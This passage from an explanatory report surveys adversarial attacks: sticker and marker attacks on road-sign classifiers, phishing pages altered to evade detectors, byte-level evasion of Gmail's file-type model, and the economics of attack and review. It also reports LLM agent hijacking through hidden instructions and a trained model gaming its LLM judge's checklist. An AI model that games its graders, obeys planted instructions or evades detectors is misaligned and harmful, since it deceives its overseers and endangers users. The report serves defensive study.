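A second judge can help detect this. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the answers to 1,000 questions at each checkpoint and saw its scores fall as the training judge's rose. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps. If one judge always scores slightly higher, the gap between them stays the same, so a growing gap is the warning sign.

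A stronger judge still leaves some errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the three checking models rejected 15% to 21% of new credits on the medical questions, with no upward trend. The checklist was also a problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A person checking a sample should therefore compare answers from before and after training without the checklist, and ask which would be more useful to someone asking the question.

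## Stickers and markings on road signs

Everyone who drives past an altered road sign can see it, so an attacker cannot count on the change going unnoticed. In 2017 researchers got a program to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few black and white stickers on it. Gilmer and colleagues call the altered stop sign perhaps the most common example that papers on defences use to justify their work.

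Such an attack can hurt someone only if a program misreads the sign, the car then does the wrong thing, and somebody is in the way. Researchers have made programs misread signs many times, but they have produced wrong driving decisions mainly in simulators.

### Computing the stickers

A pattern tuned to one photograph of a sign tends to fail on the next, because the distance, angle and light have changed. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore photographed signs under many conditions, added artificial variations, and searched for a single pattern that worked on all the pictures:

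$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\;\lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p+\text{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

As in the standard perturbation test, $\delta$ is the change to the image. The mask $M$ is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 everywhere else. The first term keeps the change small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Each $x_i$ is a picture of the sign, and $T_i$ moves and turns the stickers to match that picture. $J$ is small when the classifier $f$ gives the label the attacker wants, $y^*$, so the last term is low for patterns that work on average across the pictures.

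To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first searched for a change that could cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured a few strong changes over many weak ones. This showed which areas affected the classifier most. They then used a mask to limit the change to those areas, ran the search again, printed the result and stuck it on a real stop sign.

The attack was white-box, and the researchers had built both classifiers themselves. One distinguished 17 kinds of American sign, and the other used German signs, with American stop signs swapped in. The researchers cropped every picture by hand, so neither classifier had to find the sign in a street scene. For the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. An attempt succeeded only if the classifier gave the speed limit they had chosen.

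| Test | American-sign classifier | German-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from 15 fixed positions | 100% | 80% |
| Drive-by video | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Partly random cropping | 70% | 60% |

Other stickers, imitating graffiti of the words "love" and "hate", worked from 10 of the 15 positions. They failed only from positions within 10 feet of the sign, where a correct reading would come too late for a moving car to stop.

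Morris (2017), in *Researchers show how simple stickers could trick self driving cars*, quotes the researchers as saying that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars".

### Visible but not suspicious

Eykholt and colleagues shaped the stickers to look like graffiti because people expect vandalism on street signs and ignore it. A driver who sees black and white rectangles on a stop sign can still read the word "stop" and has no reason to wonder how a computer would classify the sign. As with the odd adverbs in pupils' answers, people can see the change without suspecting an attack, so the notice rate could be close to zero even if every driver sees the stickers.

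That is plausible, but the paper supports it with a photograph of real graffiti on a stop sign, not a survey of drivers. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 people about a related attack. Its patterns imitate logos or street art, but a car reads them as traffic signs. Of the participants, 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12% to 14% for two older kinds of pattern that look like noise. So most participants found even the disguised patterns odd, although presumably few would report an odd picture on a wall.

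### The knocked-over sign

Gilmer and colleagues object that an attacker can make a car miss a stop sign in much easier ways, such as putting a bag over it, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it down. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning or of the car, and knocking the sign down works against any camera at any angle.

They also point out that signs can be missing or spurious without an attacker. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and shops sell T-shirts with speed limits printed on them. A safe car must already cope with these cases, so it should also cope with stickers.

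Stickers have both of the advantages that Gilmer and colleagues concede to subtle attacks, which are deniability and later discovery. Drivers can see that a stop sign is down, and one of them will probably report it, while a sign with stickers may stay up for a long time. If the police catch someone putting up the stickers, they will probably take them for an ordinary vandal.

Stickers affect only machines, while a fallen sign also affects human drivers. Stickers would therefore suit an attacker who wants to discredit one company's cars without endangering everybody at the junction. But an attentive driver can still see the stop sign and brake, so the stickers are dangerous mainly when the car has no driver or its driver has stopped paying attention.

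Finally, some attackers may need a specific wrong reading, for example to make a car speed up, which knocking down a sign cannot do. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), which uses invisible light instead of stickers, tests attacks that turn a speed limit into the lowest or highest one available, or turn a stop sign into a speed limit. The stop sign attack was the hardest, probably because a stop sign looks so different from a speed limit sign. An attacker could put up a fake speed limit sign instead, but passing drivers could read it too.

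These replies explain why somebody might prefer stickers to a hammer, but they don't address the point about safe design. A car that drives into a junction at full speed because it misread one sign has a design flaw, whether or not an attacker caused the misreading.

### What a person can do with a marker pen

In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied how little equipment an attacker needs. Their program designs a few straight black lines to change an image classifier's answer, and a person copies them by eye. The program repeatedly adds ten random lines, keeps those that influence the classifier most, and adjusts their positions. In a test on 500 photographs of everyday objects, one line changed the answer for 15.2% of them, four lines for 54.8% and nine for 81.8%.

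Those figures are for computer-drawn lines. To allow for human error, the program tested four flawed copies of each design and searched for lines that still worked. In each copy, it moved the ends of the lines by up to 2.5% of the image's width or height and erased about a quarter of the ink.

Four volunteers copied the designs onto printed photographs with a black marker, and the researchers scanned the results. Printing and scanning alone changed the classifier's answer for about a third of the unmarked photographs, so the researchers excluded those. Among the remaining cases where the computer-drawn lines had changed the answer, the hand-drawn lines also changed it 77.8% of the time if the design allowed for error and 46.2% if it did not.

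When people drew the lines on paper, designs with fewer lines worked better. Among designs that allowed for error, those with three to seven lines succeeded every time, while those with eight to twelve succeeded 68.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to copy many lines accurately. However, the percentages are consistent with as few as eight drawings in the smaller group, so the difference may be due to chance.

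In a second test, the volunteers put black tape around a paper cup, without touching the cup, and all four fooled the classifier.

The lines are therefore easy to draw but harder to design. The program needed full access to the classifier and up to 10,000 rounds of adjustment for each picture. Someone with those resources could publish a design for others to copy. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) also reduces the effort by using plain stickers that go in the same place on every sign, so the attacker doesn't need a new design for each one.

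The marker-pen attack rarely produced a label chosen in advance, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a specific wrong reading. Khachaturov and colleagues also did not test it on a road sign or a car.

### Hiding signs from production cars

Many ordinary cars now read road signs and show them on the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four such cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They do not say which four, only that they are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year.

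The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from detection software, including a later version of the 2017 sticker method. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they computed the patterns on two public models and relied on the cars making the same mistakes as those models. They drove each car past the altered signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, three times for each combination of car, sign and pattern. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when it should have.

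Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three. Both targeted the same car's recognition of the stop sign, and one used the sticker method. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for their patterns on unfamiliar models. Three runs are too few to rule out any single attack, since one that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. But the 28 combinations failed in all 84 runs, so attacks that usually work must be rare among them.

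Part of the explanation may be that cars remember signs. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. With such a car, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the camera at every moment until the car has passed. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. If the camera has $m$ separate chances to read the sign and the attack works on each with probability $x$, then

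$$P(\text{sign stays hidden})=x^m\qquad P(\text{false sign appears})=1-(1-x)^m$$

| Chances to read the sign | Hidden, $x$ = 50% | False sign, $x$ = 50% | Hidden, $x$ = 90% | False sign, $x$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 81% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% | 59% | almost 100% |

Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with a more detailed version of this formula. Even for an attacker with full access to the model, the sticker method's success rate fell from 56.8% of video frames to an estimated 6.6% of approaches to the sign. Another published method seemed about three times better at hiding signs than at faking them when the researchers counted frames. When they accounted for memory, it was better at faking signs (87.6%) than at hiding them (45.1%).

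Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack. The slow driving may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. If a sign is visible for 30 metres and the car needs one second to memorise it, the car has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only two at 30 mph. An attack that blocks each chance 90% of the time would hide the sign on about 25% of slow approaches and 81% of fast ones.

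### Showing them false signs

Ma and colleagues' results fit the prediction that false signs are easier to create. They drove two production cars past their disguised patterns, ten times in each setup, and in 97% of the runs the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign that did not exist.

The patterns work because people and programs rely on different features. Only 19% of people recognised stop signs generated without the word "stop", but the program, which depended more on shape and colour, still recognised them 82% of the time.

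Using a false sign also partly avoids the objection that an attacker could simply knock a sign over, because the attacker need not touch a real sign and can put the pattern on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. Ma and colleagues argue that this breaks no traffic rules. That may be true of the picture, but a court would probably also consider why someone put it there.

### From the dashboard to the brakes

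A car can show the wrong symbol on its dashboard and still make the right driving decision. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) simulated how missed signs affect a self-driving car's decisions. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often object detectors (programs that find and label things in images) still saw the sign at each distance. They then fed those rates into a simulated car with software for tracking objects, planning and braking.

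The best attack fooled its detector in 71.2% of cases, yet no attack made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The attacks failed at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres one of the detectors still detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. Redesigning the attacks around the braking distance raised the share of runs with a violation by around 70 percentage points. The earlier absence of violations therefore reflected a weakness in the older attacks and does not show that the cars were safe.

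False stop signs have done better in simulators here too. Ma and colleagues' pattern made a simulated car stop needlessly in all ten runs, while three older patterns never did. The car recognised the new pattern from farther away, so it had time to react.

In *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), the false stop sign is a pattern hidden in a picture of a red camellia on a pedestrian's T-shirt. A single pedestrian never stopped the simulated car, because a shirt is much smaller than a stop sign. Two pedestrians with half the flower each also failed when they stood still. When they walked along with the car so that the two halves lined up for its camera, they stopped it in up to half the runs. However, the car has to be slow enough for them to keep pace, and they could also stop such a slow car by stepping in front of it.

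Other tests used real signs but did not measure how a car drove. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test vehicle that approached a printed, altered stop sign. Its object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but a second program that outlines objects in the same camera image still found it, and this disagreement revealed the attack. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two printed bars covered about 19% of a real speed limit sign. Ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 photographs, and classifiers with extra training did so in 12. However, the camera was never more than 4.6 metres away, and a moving car would need to read the sign from much farther away.

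Plain written commands may again work as attacks when cars use language models. *CHAI* (2025) shows that signs with written directions can get a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, to order a turn. In a simulated city, the same kind of attack diverted a drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs. People can also read these signs, which makes the signs more like a student's visible command to a grader than like graffiti.

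### From a wrong decision to harm

A car that runs a stop sign hits something only if another car or a pedestrian is crossing, and braking for a false sign causes a collision only if the car behind is too close or too slow to react. None of these experiments measured harm, and the researchers took care to avoid causing any by using an empty parking roof and keeping the altered signs out of sight of public roads.

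The production-car study recorded only what the dashboards showed, but in announcing it, UC Irvine (2025) said that such attacks can lead to emergency braking and speeding. That is possible in a car that acts on the signs it reads.

There appears to be no documented case of anyone using adversarial stickers against cars on a public road. An attack could have gone unrecognized, because the stickers could look like graffiti and the car's mistake could pass for an ordinary software error. But a lack of attacks would be unsurprising if people who want to cause trouble at a junction can already pull down the sign.

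## Phishing pages altered to pass a detector

Attacks with computed stickers on road signs may never have happened outside experiments, but criminals routinely get fake web pages past automated detectors. A phishing page imitates a trusted website, such as PayPal's login page, to steal passwords or card numbers. Browsers and security companies check pages automatically, so a phishing page has to get past a detector as well as fool the victim.

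A pupil can collect marks from a grading program that no teacher checks, but a phisher must fool a person as well as the detector, because the phisher needs that person's password. The page therefore cannot look so odd that the person stops believing it. However, the person is trying to log in or track a parcel and is not looking for fakes.

### Why a perfect copy is a risk

Many detectors now compare screenshots of pages. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe one that belongs to a security company they call Sigma. It compares each page with screenshots of well-known brands' websites and calculates a confidence score for whether the page imitates one of them. If the score is high, Sigma treats the page as phishing. If it is low, Sigma lets the page through, since it probably belongs to a business that is not in the detector's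 set of brands. Pages in between wait for review by human analysts, and users can open them in the meantime unless another of Sigma's defences blocks them.

The phisher therefore has to balance two things. If $N$ people follow the link, $e$ is the chance that the detector lets the page through, and $b$ is the share of people who then believe it, the expected number of people fooled is

$$N\times e\times b$$

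A closer copy raises $b$ but tends to lower $e$ if the detector looks for resemblance. An alteration helps the phisher only if it raises the product $be$.

A company could catch more phishing pages by accepting more false alarms, but users do not tolerate many genuine websites being blocked. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors from the research literature. Phishpedia caught 57% of a sample of 4,190 real phishing pages but also flagged 16% of genuine pages. PhishIntention, a related detector that also checks whether a page asks for a password, flagged no genuine pages but caught only 49% of the phishing pages.

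### What phishers changed

Academic attacks often compute gradients, which means using a model's internal parameters to find the small changes to an input that would most change its output. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that actual attackers use simpler tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand.

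Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, so its results might have been uncertain even if the phishers had not tried to evade it. Two researchers also examined 100 pages that the detector had handled poorly and noted how each phisher seemed to have avoided detection. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts. The most common alterations were a company name in an unusual style (25 pages), a blurry logo (23) and cropping (20). Others included a missing company name (16), no logo (13), a different logo (12), a stretched logo (11) and a background pattern (8). The full list adds up to 147, so some pages had more than one alteration. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that these techniques are decades old.

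Nobody can tell from a phishing page alone whether an alteration was deliberate. A phisher may have blurred a logo to confuse the detector or may have copied a poor image, and the only way to be certain would be to ask the phisher. The researchers also had no proof that the alteration they noted was what confused the detector.

The sample is also biased because it includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A page classified as harmless with high confidence would presumably never have entered the queue, and a phisher who successfully used gradients to alter a page would have produced one of that kind. The study is therefore good evidence that crude alterations are common but weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients even though nobody can prove it yet.

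They also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so an attack that uses few queries can still take a long time.

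Ji and colleagues had a much larger collection, about 451,000 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They reviewed 1,000 misses by each of four logo-based detectors. Visible differences, such as a missing logo, different colours or added text, accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses, depending on the detector. Here too, the phisher's intention is often unclear. For three of the detectors, 10% to 19% of the misses involved an outdated logo, which could just mean the phisher copied an old page.

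In the remaining misses, the logo looked much like the real one. Ji and colleagues suggest that some phishers may make subtle changes to keep the similarity score below the detector's threshold. That is possible, but a score below the threshold is not evidence of a deliberate change, because every page the detector misses has one.

They then altered the logos on genuine login pages and paired the pages with misspelled web addresses, as a phisher might. The table shows how often two of the detectors caught these pages.

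| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 24% |
| Computed changes that are hard to see | 59% | 21% |
| Capital and small letters switched | 36% | 11% |
| Blurred | 32% | 9% |
| Removed | 11% | 1% |

The crude changes weakened the detector far more than the computed ones. Only the computed changes had to stay nearly invisible, and a detector that compares logos has little to compare when a page has no logo. Other kinds of detector are less affected. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) found in *SpacePhish* that easy, realistic alterations reduced the performance of phishing detectors by 3% to 10%, and that the most realistic ones had no clear effect on some detectors.

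### What victims notice

Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people, mostly from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 18 phishing pages that had evaded Sigma's stricter threshold and two genuine pages. They advertised the study as a survey about website content and never mentioned phishing, because people who expect a fake look harder for one. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's webpage.

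The fakes got an average rating of about 4. People with a strong interest in IT were only slightly more sceptical than people who used computers only when they had to (3.98 against 4.27). Participants who knew a brand were, if anything, easier to fool than those who didn't (4.14 against 3.96).

The study measured agreement, so it gives no detection rates. But for three of the fakes, it reports how many of the 103 German-speaking participants gave a rating of 3 or lower.

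| Fake page | Place in the survey | Rated 3 or lower | What participants criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1st | 8% | Very little |
| Netflix | 10th | 16% | Squeezed logo, odd fonts, tabs in the wrong place |
| Netflix | 18th | 59% | Outdated logo, wrong colours, no films, a login page that looked like a registration form |

The researchers put the most convincing pages first to avoid raising suspicion early. By the 18th page, participants had already seen many things that looked odd, which may partly explain the 59%. The question was also vague, since someone could agree that a screenshot showed Netflix's page and still hesitate to enter a password.

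Yuan and colleagues measured detection, but under conditions that favoured the participants. They told 470 American adults that the study was about phishing and showed each of them 15 screenshots, 8 of which were fakes. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector, including some of the 100 real phishing pages from 2022 and others that the researchers had altered.

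| Type of phishing page | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| New background, extra images at the bottom, or password visible as typed | 50–56% |
| Real evasive pages | 63% |
| Typing errors added | 85% |

People caught a few misspelled words much more often than a new background, even though the background changes far more of the picture. Readers of short reviews were also fairly good at spotting altered words. Of the 89 comments the researchers analysed about pages with a new background, only 3 mentioned the background, and about half gave some other reason for suspecting the page.

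Someone who distrusts a login page can close it for any reason, without proving anything. A teacher who suspects a pupil of cheating, by contrast, needs to say what is wrong and may do harm by being mistaken. Participants rejected 12% to 14% of the genuine pages, but in real life such mistakes would usually waste only a little of their time.

These figures also give a rough idea of what evasion costs a phisher. About 49% of participants believed the ordinary pages and 37% the real evasive ones, so the evasive pages lost roughly a quarter of their potential victims. If a detector lets through 10% of ordinary pages, altered pages come out ahead once it lets through more than about 13% of them:

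$$0.10\times\frac{0.49}{0.37}\approx 0.13$$

For pages with typing errors, which only 15% of participants believed, the figure is about 33%. The two groups of real pages imitated different brands and may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the alterations. But it suggests that a phisher can accept a fairly noticeable flaw if the detector is good at catching clean copies.

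### Why a few victims are enough

A single teacher who recognises a trick can stop it, but someone who recognises a phishing page usually protects only themselves, and the phisher can still target other visitors.

Even on the least convincing of the three pages in the Draganovic study, 41% of the participants gave a rating of 4 or 5. If 1,000 people open such a page and one in 20 of those who see nothing wrong types in a password, the phisher gets about 20 passwords. A page as convincing as the fake Instagram one would bring in about 46, but 20 may well be enough to justify the effort of setting up a page.

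A visitor who reports the page can protect others, however. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied messages from five companies over ten months. The messages had passed every layer of security, and the recipients had recognised and reported them. If each person who sees a page has a chance $f$ of falling for it and a chance $r$ of reporting it, the expected number of victims before the first report is

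$$\frac{f}{r}$$

If 5% of recipients fall for the page and 2% report it, an average of 2.5 people will fall for it before the first report, and more will before somebody acts on that report. A conspicuous flaw reduces the number of victims because fewer people fall for the page and more have a reason to report it. Reporting is most useful when many people in one organisation get the same message and a security team can block the page for all of them. It helps less when people get the message at home, since there may be nobody to block the page for the next person.

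### Thirteen bytes in an email attachment

Victims can see a phisher's alterations, but nobody sees the altered part of the files studied in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). Gmail checks attachments for malicious software, but running its most thorough checks on every file would be too slow and expensive. A small model called Magika therefore helps identify each file's type, so that Gmail can send the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, Gmail may send it to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs.

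White-box access was a realistic assumption here, though it is usually a generous one. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using a version with the same parameters, so anyone could download the model and compute gradients on it.

The researchers got Magika to misidentify 90% of files across seven common file types by changing at most 13 bytes in each file, without affecting how the files worked. With more changes, Magika misidentified every file. These figures are for Magika alone, and Gmail has other checks. The researchers demonstrated the complete attack with one malicious PDF, which they chose because popular antivirus programs did not detect it. With Gmail's permission, they emailed it to their own account, and Gmail delivered it.

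The thirteen-byte change is hard to notice because the recipient sees the document, not its bytes, and could not tell whether somebody had changed 10 of them or 1,000. User training therefore would not help against the attack, and the defence has to be in the software. Nasr and colleagues count the bytes mainly to measure how difficult the attack is.

Google has since put a hardened version of Magika into Gmail. Against this version, even an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Just retraining the model and keeping the new parameters private would have helped less. When the researchers tested this defense, attacks computed on a similar model still worked 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, and an attacker who trained several substitute models did better.

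Nasr and colleagues present this as a real setting in which an attacker would have good reason to compute gradients. The parameters were public, and the usual alternative, disguising the malware from a specialised scanner, is laborious. A phisher, by contrast, typically faces a private detector and has an easy alternative, which is to use a blurry logo.

### Whether AI tools have made evasion cheaper

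The phishing data from 2022 predate the release of ChatGPT by a few months. The argument that real attackers prefer simple tactics depends on how much effort or money the alternatives require, and AI tools may have changed that. No study appears to have measured whether they have. The paper by Ji and colleagues came out in 2025, but the latest phishing pages in its dataset are from July 2023.

Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes phishing kits (ready-made software for running fake pages) that can vary the layout, background, logo and colours almost without limit. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) says that regenerating a kit's code takes minutes, but does not measure the time. Ordinary software can do both, so neither report shows what AI has added. If varying a page already took this little effort, AI cannot have reduced that effort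 by much.

AI could matter more for people who build such kits. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious marks in common, not the optimisation. AI coding tools speed up this kind of engineering, so they will most likely lead to a greater variety of crude alterations rather than a switch to gradient-based methods. Language models also write correctly spelled text in many languages, which removes the spelling mistakes that participants in the Yuan study caught most reliably.

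Attacks like the one on Gmail could also become more common. Nasr and colleagues note that malware writers often lack the expertise to construct adversarial examples, and an AI assistant might now provide it. But the assistant cannot give them access to the target. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, still consider white-box access highly unrealistic for intrusion detection systems on a company's network, because outsiders can neither inspect nor query them. An attacker without access has to train a substitute model and hope that the attack also works on the target, as it did about a third of the time against the retrained Magika.

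## Calculating when an attack pays and when a defence does

A phisher uses a blurry logo because it takes almost no effort and still fools enough people. Pupils, job applicants and authors make similar trade-offs, and a short formula shows which factors matter most. The organisation that runs the program also has trade-offs to weigh. It can pay people to review inputs or switch to a model that is harder to fool but usually makes more ordinary mistakes.

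### What an attempt is worth

Let $s$ be the attack success rate, $g$ the gain from a success and $k$ the attacker effort, with gain and effort in the same unit, such as dollars. If $r$ is the review rate and $d$ the notice rate, a person catches the attempt with probability $rd$. Suppose getting caught cancels the gain and brings a penalty $L$. The expected payoff is then

$$(1-rd)\,s\,g-rd\,L-k$$

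and the attack stops paying once

$$rd>\frac{sg-k}{sg+L}$$

In this invented example, an attack works half the time, gains 100 and costs 1. The table shows how much review would make it unprofitable.

| Penalty | Chance of getting caught that makes it unprofitable | Review rate needed if $d$ = 90% | If $d$ = 50% | If $d$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
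| 100 | 33% | 36% | 65% | impossible |
| 400 | 11% | 12% | 22% | impossible |
| 4,900 | 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 20% |

The top row fits a pupil whose teacher only corrects the mark. With nothing to lose, the pupil should keep trying unless almost every attempt gets caught. The bottom row is closer to peer review, where a conference may reject all of an author's papers over one hidden instruction. Checking about one paper in ninety would be enough to deter that author, if the checkers recognise a hidden instruction when they see one. Experienced graders noticed inserted adverbs roughly 5% of the time. At that notice rate, even reading every answer would not deter a pupil who faces a penalty of 400.

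Making the attack more laborious helps the defender little. Raising the effort from 1 to 10 lowers the threshold for a penalty of 400 only from 10.9% to 8.9%. Effort alone deters this attacker only when it exceeds 50, the average gain from an unreviewed attempt.

*Audit Games* (2013) analyses a similar situation, in which a defender can inspect only one of several targets. The defender chooses the probability of inspecting each target and the size of the fine, which the attacker pays only if the target they attacked is inspected.

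### Complications

Reviewers rarely choose inputs purely at random. Suppose they read a random 5% plus everything an automatic check flags, and the check flags 60% of manipulated inputs and 1% of honest ones. They then review $0.60+0.40\times0.05=62\%$ of manipulated inputs, but only about 6% of all inputs if manipulation is rare. With a notice rate of 90%, the chance of getting caught is 56%, far above the 11% threshold. But if an attacker learns to avoid the flag, that chance drops to 4.5% and the attack is worthwhile again. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models the choice of alerts to investigate as a game in which attackers react to the audit policy in this way.

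Some organisations review only high scores. A failed attempt then costs the attacker nothing but effort, so the threshold becomes

$$\frac{sg-k}{s(g+L)}$$

which is 19.6% instead of 10.9% when the penalty is 400. In return, the reviewers have far fewer inputs to cover. The time they need to read 5% of all inputs would let them read half of the top tenth. Attackers can respond by aiming lower, as one Edgenuity student did with only three keywords per answer.

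Repetition helps an attacker little when every attempt carries the same cost and risk, because an attempt that loses money on average still does so the tenth time. It helps more when the attacker can reuse the work, as an applicant does by sending one résumé to a hundred employers, or can practise unobserved. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests in which its staff hid instructions in data that an AI agent handled. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with a single attempt and 80% with 25 attempts at each task.

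If every task had matched the average success rate of 57%, 25 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on all of them, so at least one task must have been very hard to hijack. Tailoring the attack to the model, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made a bigger difference. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best tailored attack succeeded 81% of the time.

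Newer models are also vulnerable. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, all 13 leading models failed at least once across more than 272,000 total attempts (Dziemian, 2026). That averages about 21,000 attempts per model, so even a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would probably have failed at least once. The result is therefore weak evidence about how likely an attacker with one try is to succeed.

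A penalty cannot deter accidental manipulation, such as when an applicant doesn't know that a downloaded template contains hidden text. It also hurts honest people whom reviewers accuse by mistake. If reviewers wrongly accuse a share $u$ of the honest inputs they read, the expected penalty for an honest person is $ruL$. In the table's 90% column, raising the penalty from 400 to 4,900 allows the review rate to fall from 12% to 1.1%. The expected penalty for an honest person hardly changes (from $48u$ to $54u$), because about a tenth as many honest people are accused but each receives a penalty about twelve times as large.

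Deterrence also depends on how likely attackers think they are to be caught. With a penalty of 400, someone who puts the chance at 5% when it is really 20% will attack and lose 41 on average. Someone who puts it at 20% when it is really 5% will hold back and miss an average gain of 26.5. Some people aren't seeking a gain. When Google searched an archive of public web pages for instructions aimed at AI systems, it found mostly experiments and pranks by individual website authors. Malicious cases still rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects more as AI tools make attacks cheaper.

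### The defender's break-even point

The standard technical defence is a robust model, which is one trained to resist manipulated inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate when such a model is worth its loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. They use five quantities:

- $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- $p$ is the share of all predictions that are attacks.
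- $z$ is the accuracy that the robust model gives up.
- $c_n$ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- $c_a$ is the cost of an error caused by an attack.

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model handles manipulated inputs as well as honest ones. The two models cost the same when

$$\underbrace{c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p}_{\text{ordinary model}}=\underbrace{c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)}_{\text{robust model}}$$

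Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves $c_a\,p\,(A-z)=c_n(1-p)\,z$, and solving for $z$ gives the largest tolerable loss of accuracy:

$$z=\frac{p\,c_a\,A}{(1-p)\,c_n+p\,c_a}$$

Anyone checking this against the paper should start from its first equation, because the simplified one that follows drops a $z$.

If the two kinds of error cost the same, the formula reduces to $z=pA$. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacks. The tolerable loss is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the tolerable loss becomes

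$$\frac{0.01\times10\times0.95}{0.99+0.01\times10}\approx 8.7\text{ points}$$

and a robust model with 86.3% accuracy would break even.

A robust model also costs more to train, since it can need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. Over $N$ predictions, if each error costs $c$, the robust model saves $Nc(pA-z)$. If it lost only half a percentage point of accuracy in the paper's example and each error cost a dollar, it would save 0.45 cents per prediction. An extra $100,000 in training costs would then take about 22 million predictions to recover.

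### Real losses of accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on four standard perturbation tests, and its last two columns apply the break-even formula to those losses. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

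| Test | Accuracy lost | Attack share needed at equal costs | If attacks cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on straight-line distance | 3.5 points | 3.7% | 0.4% |
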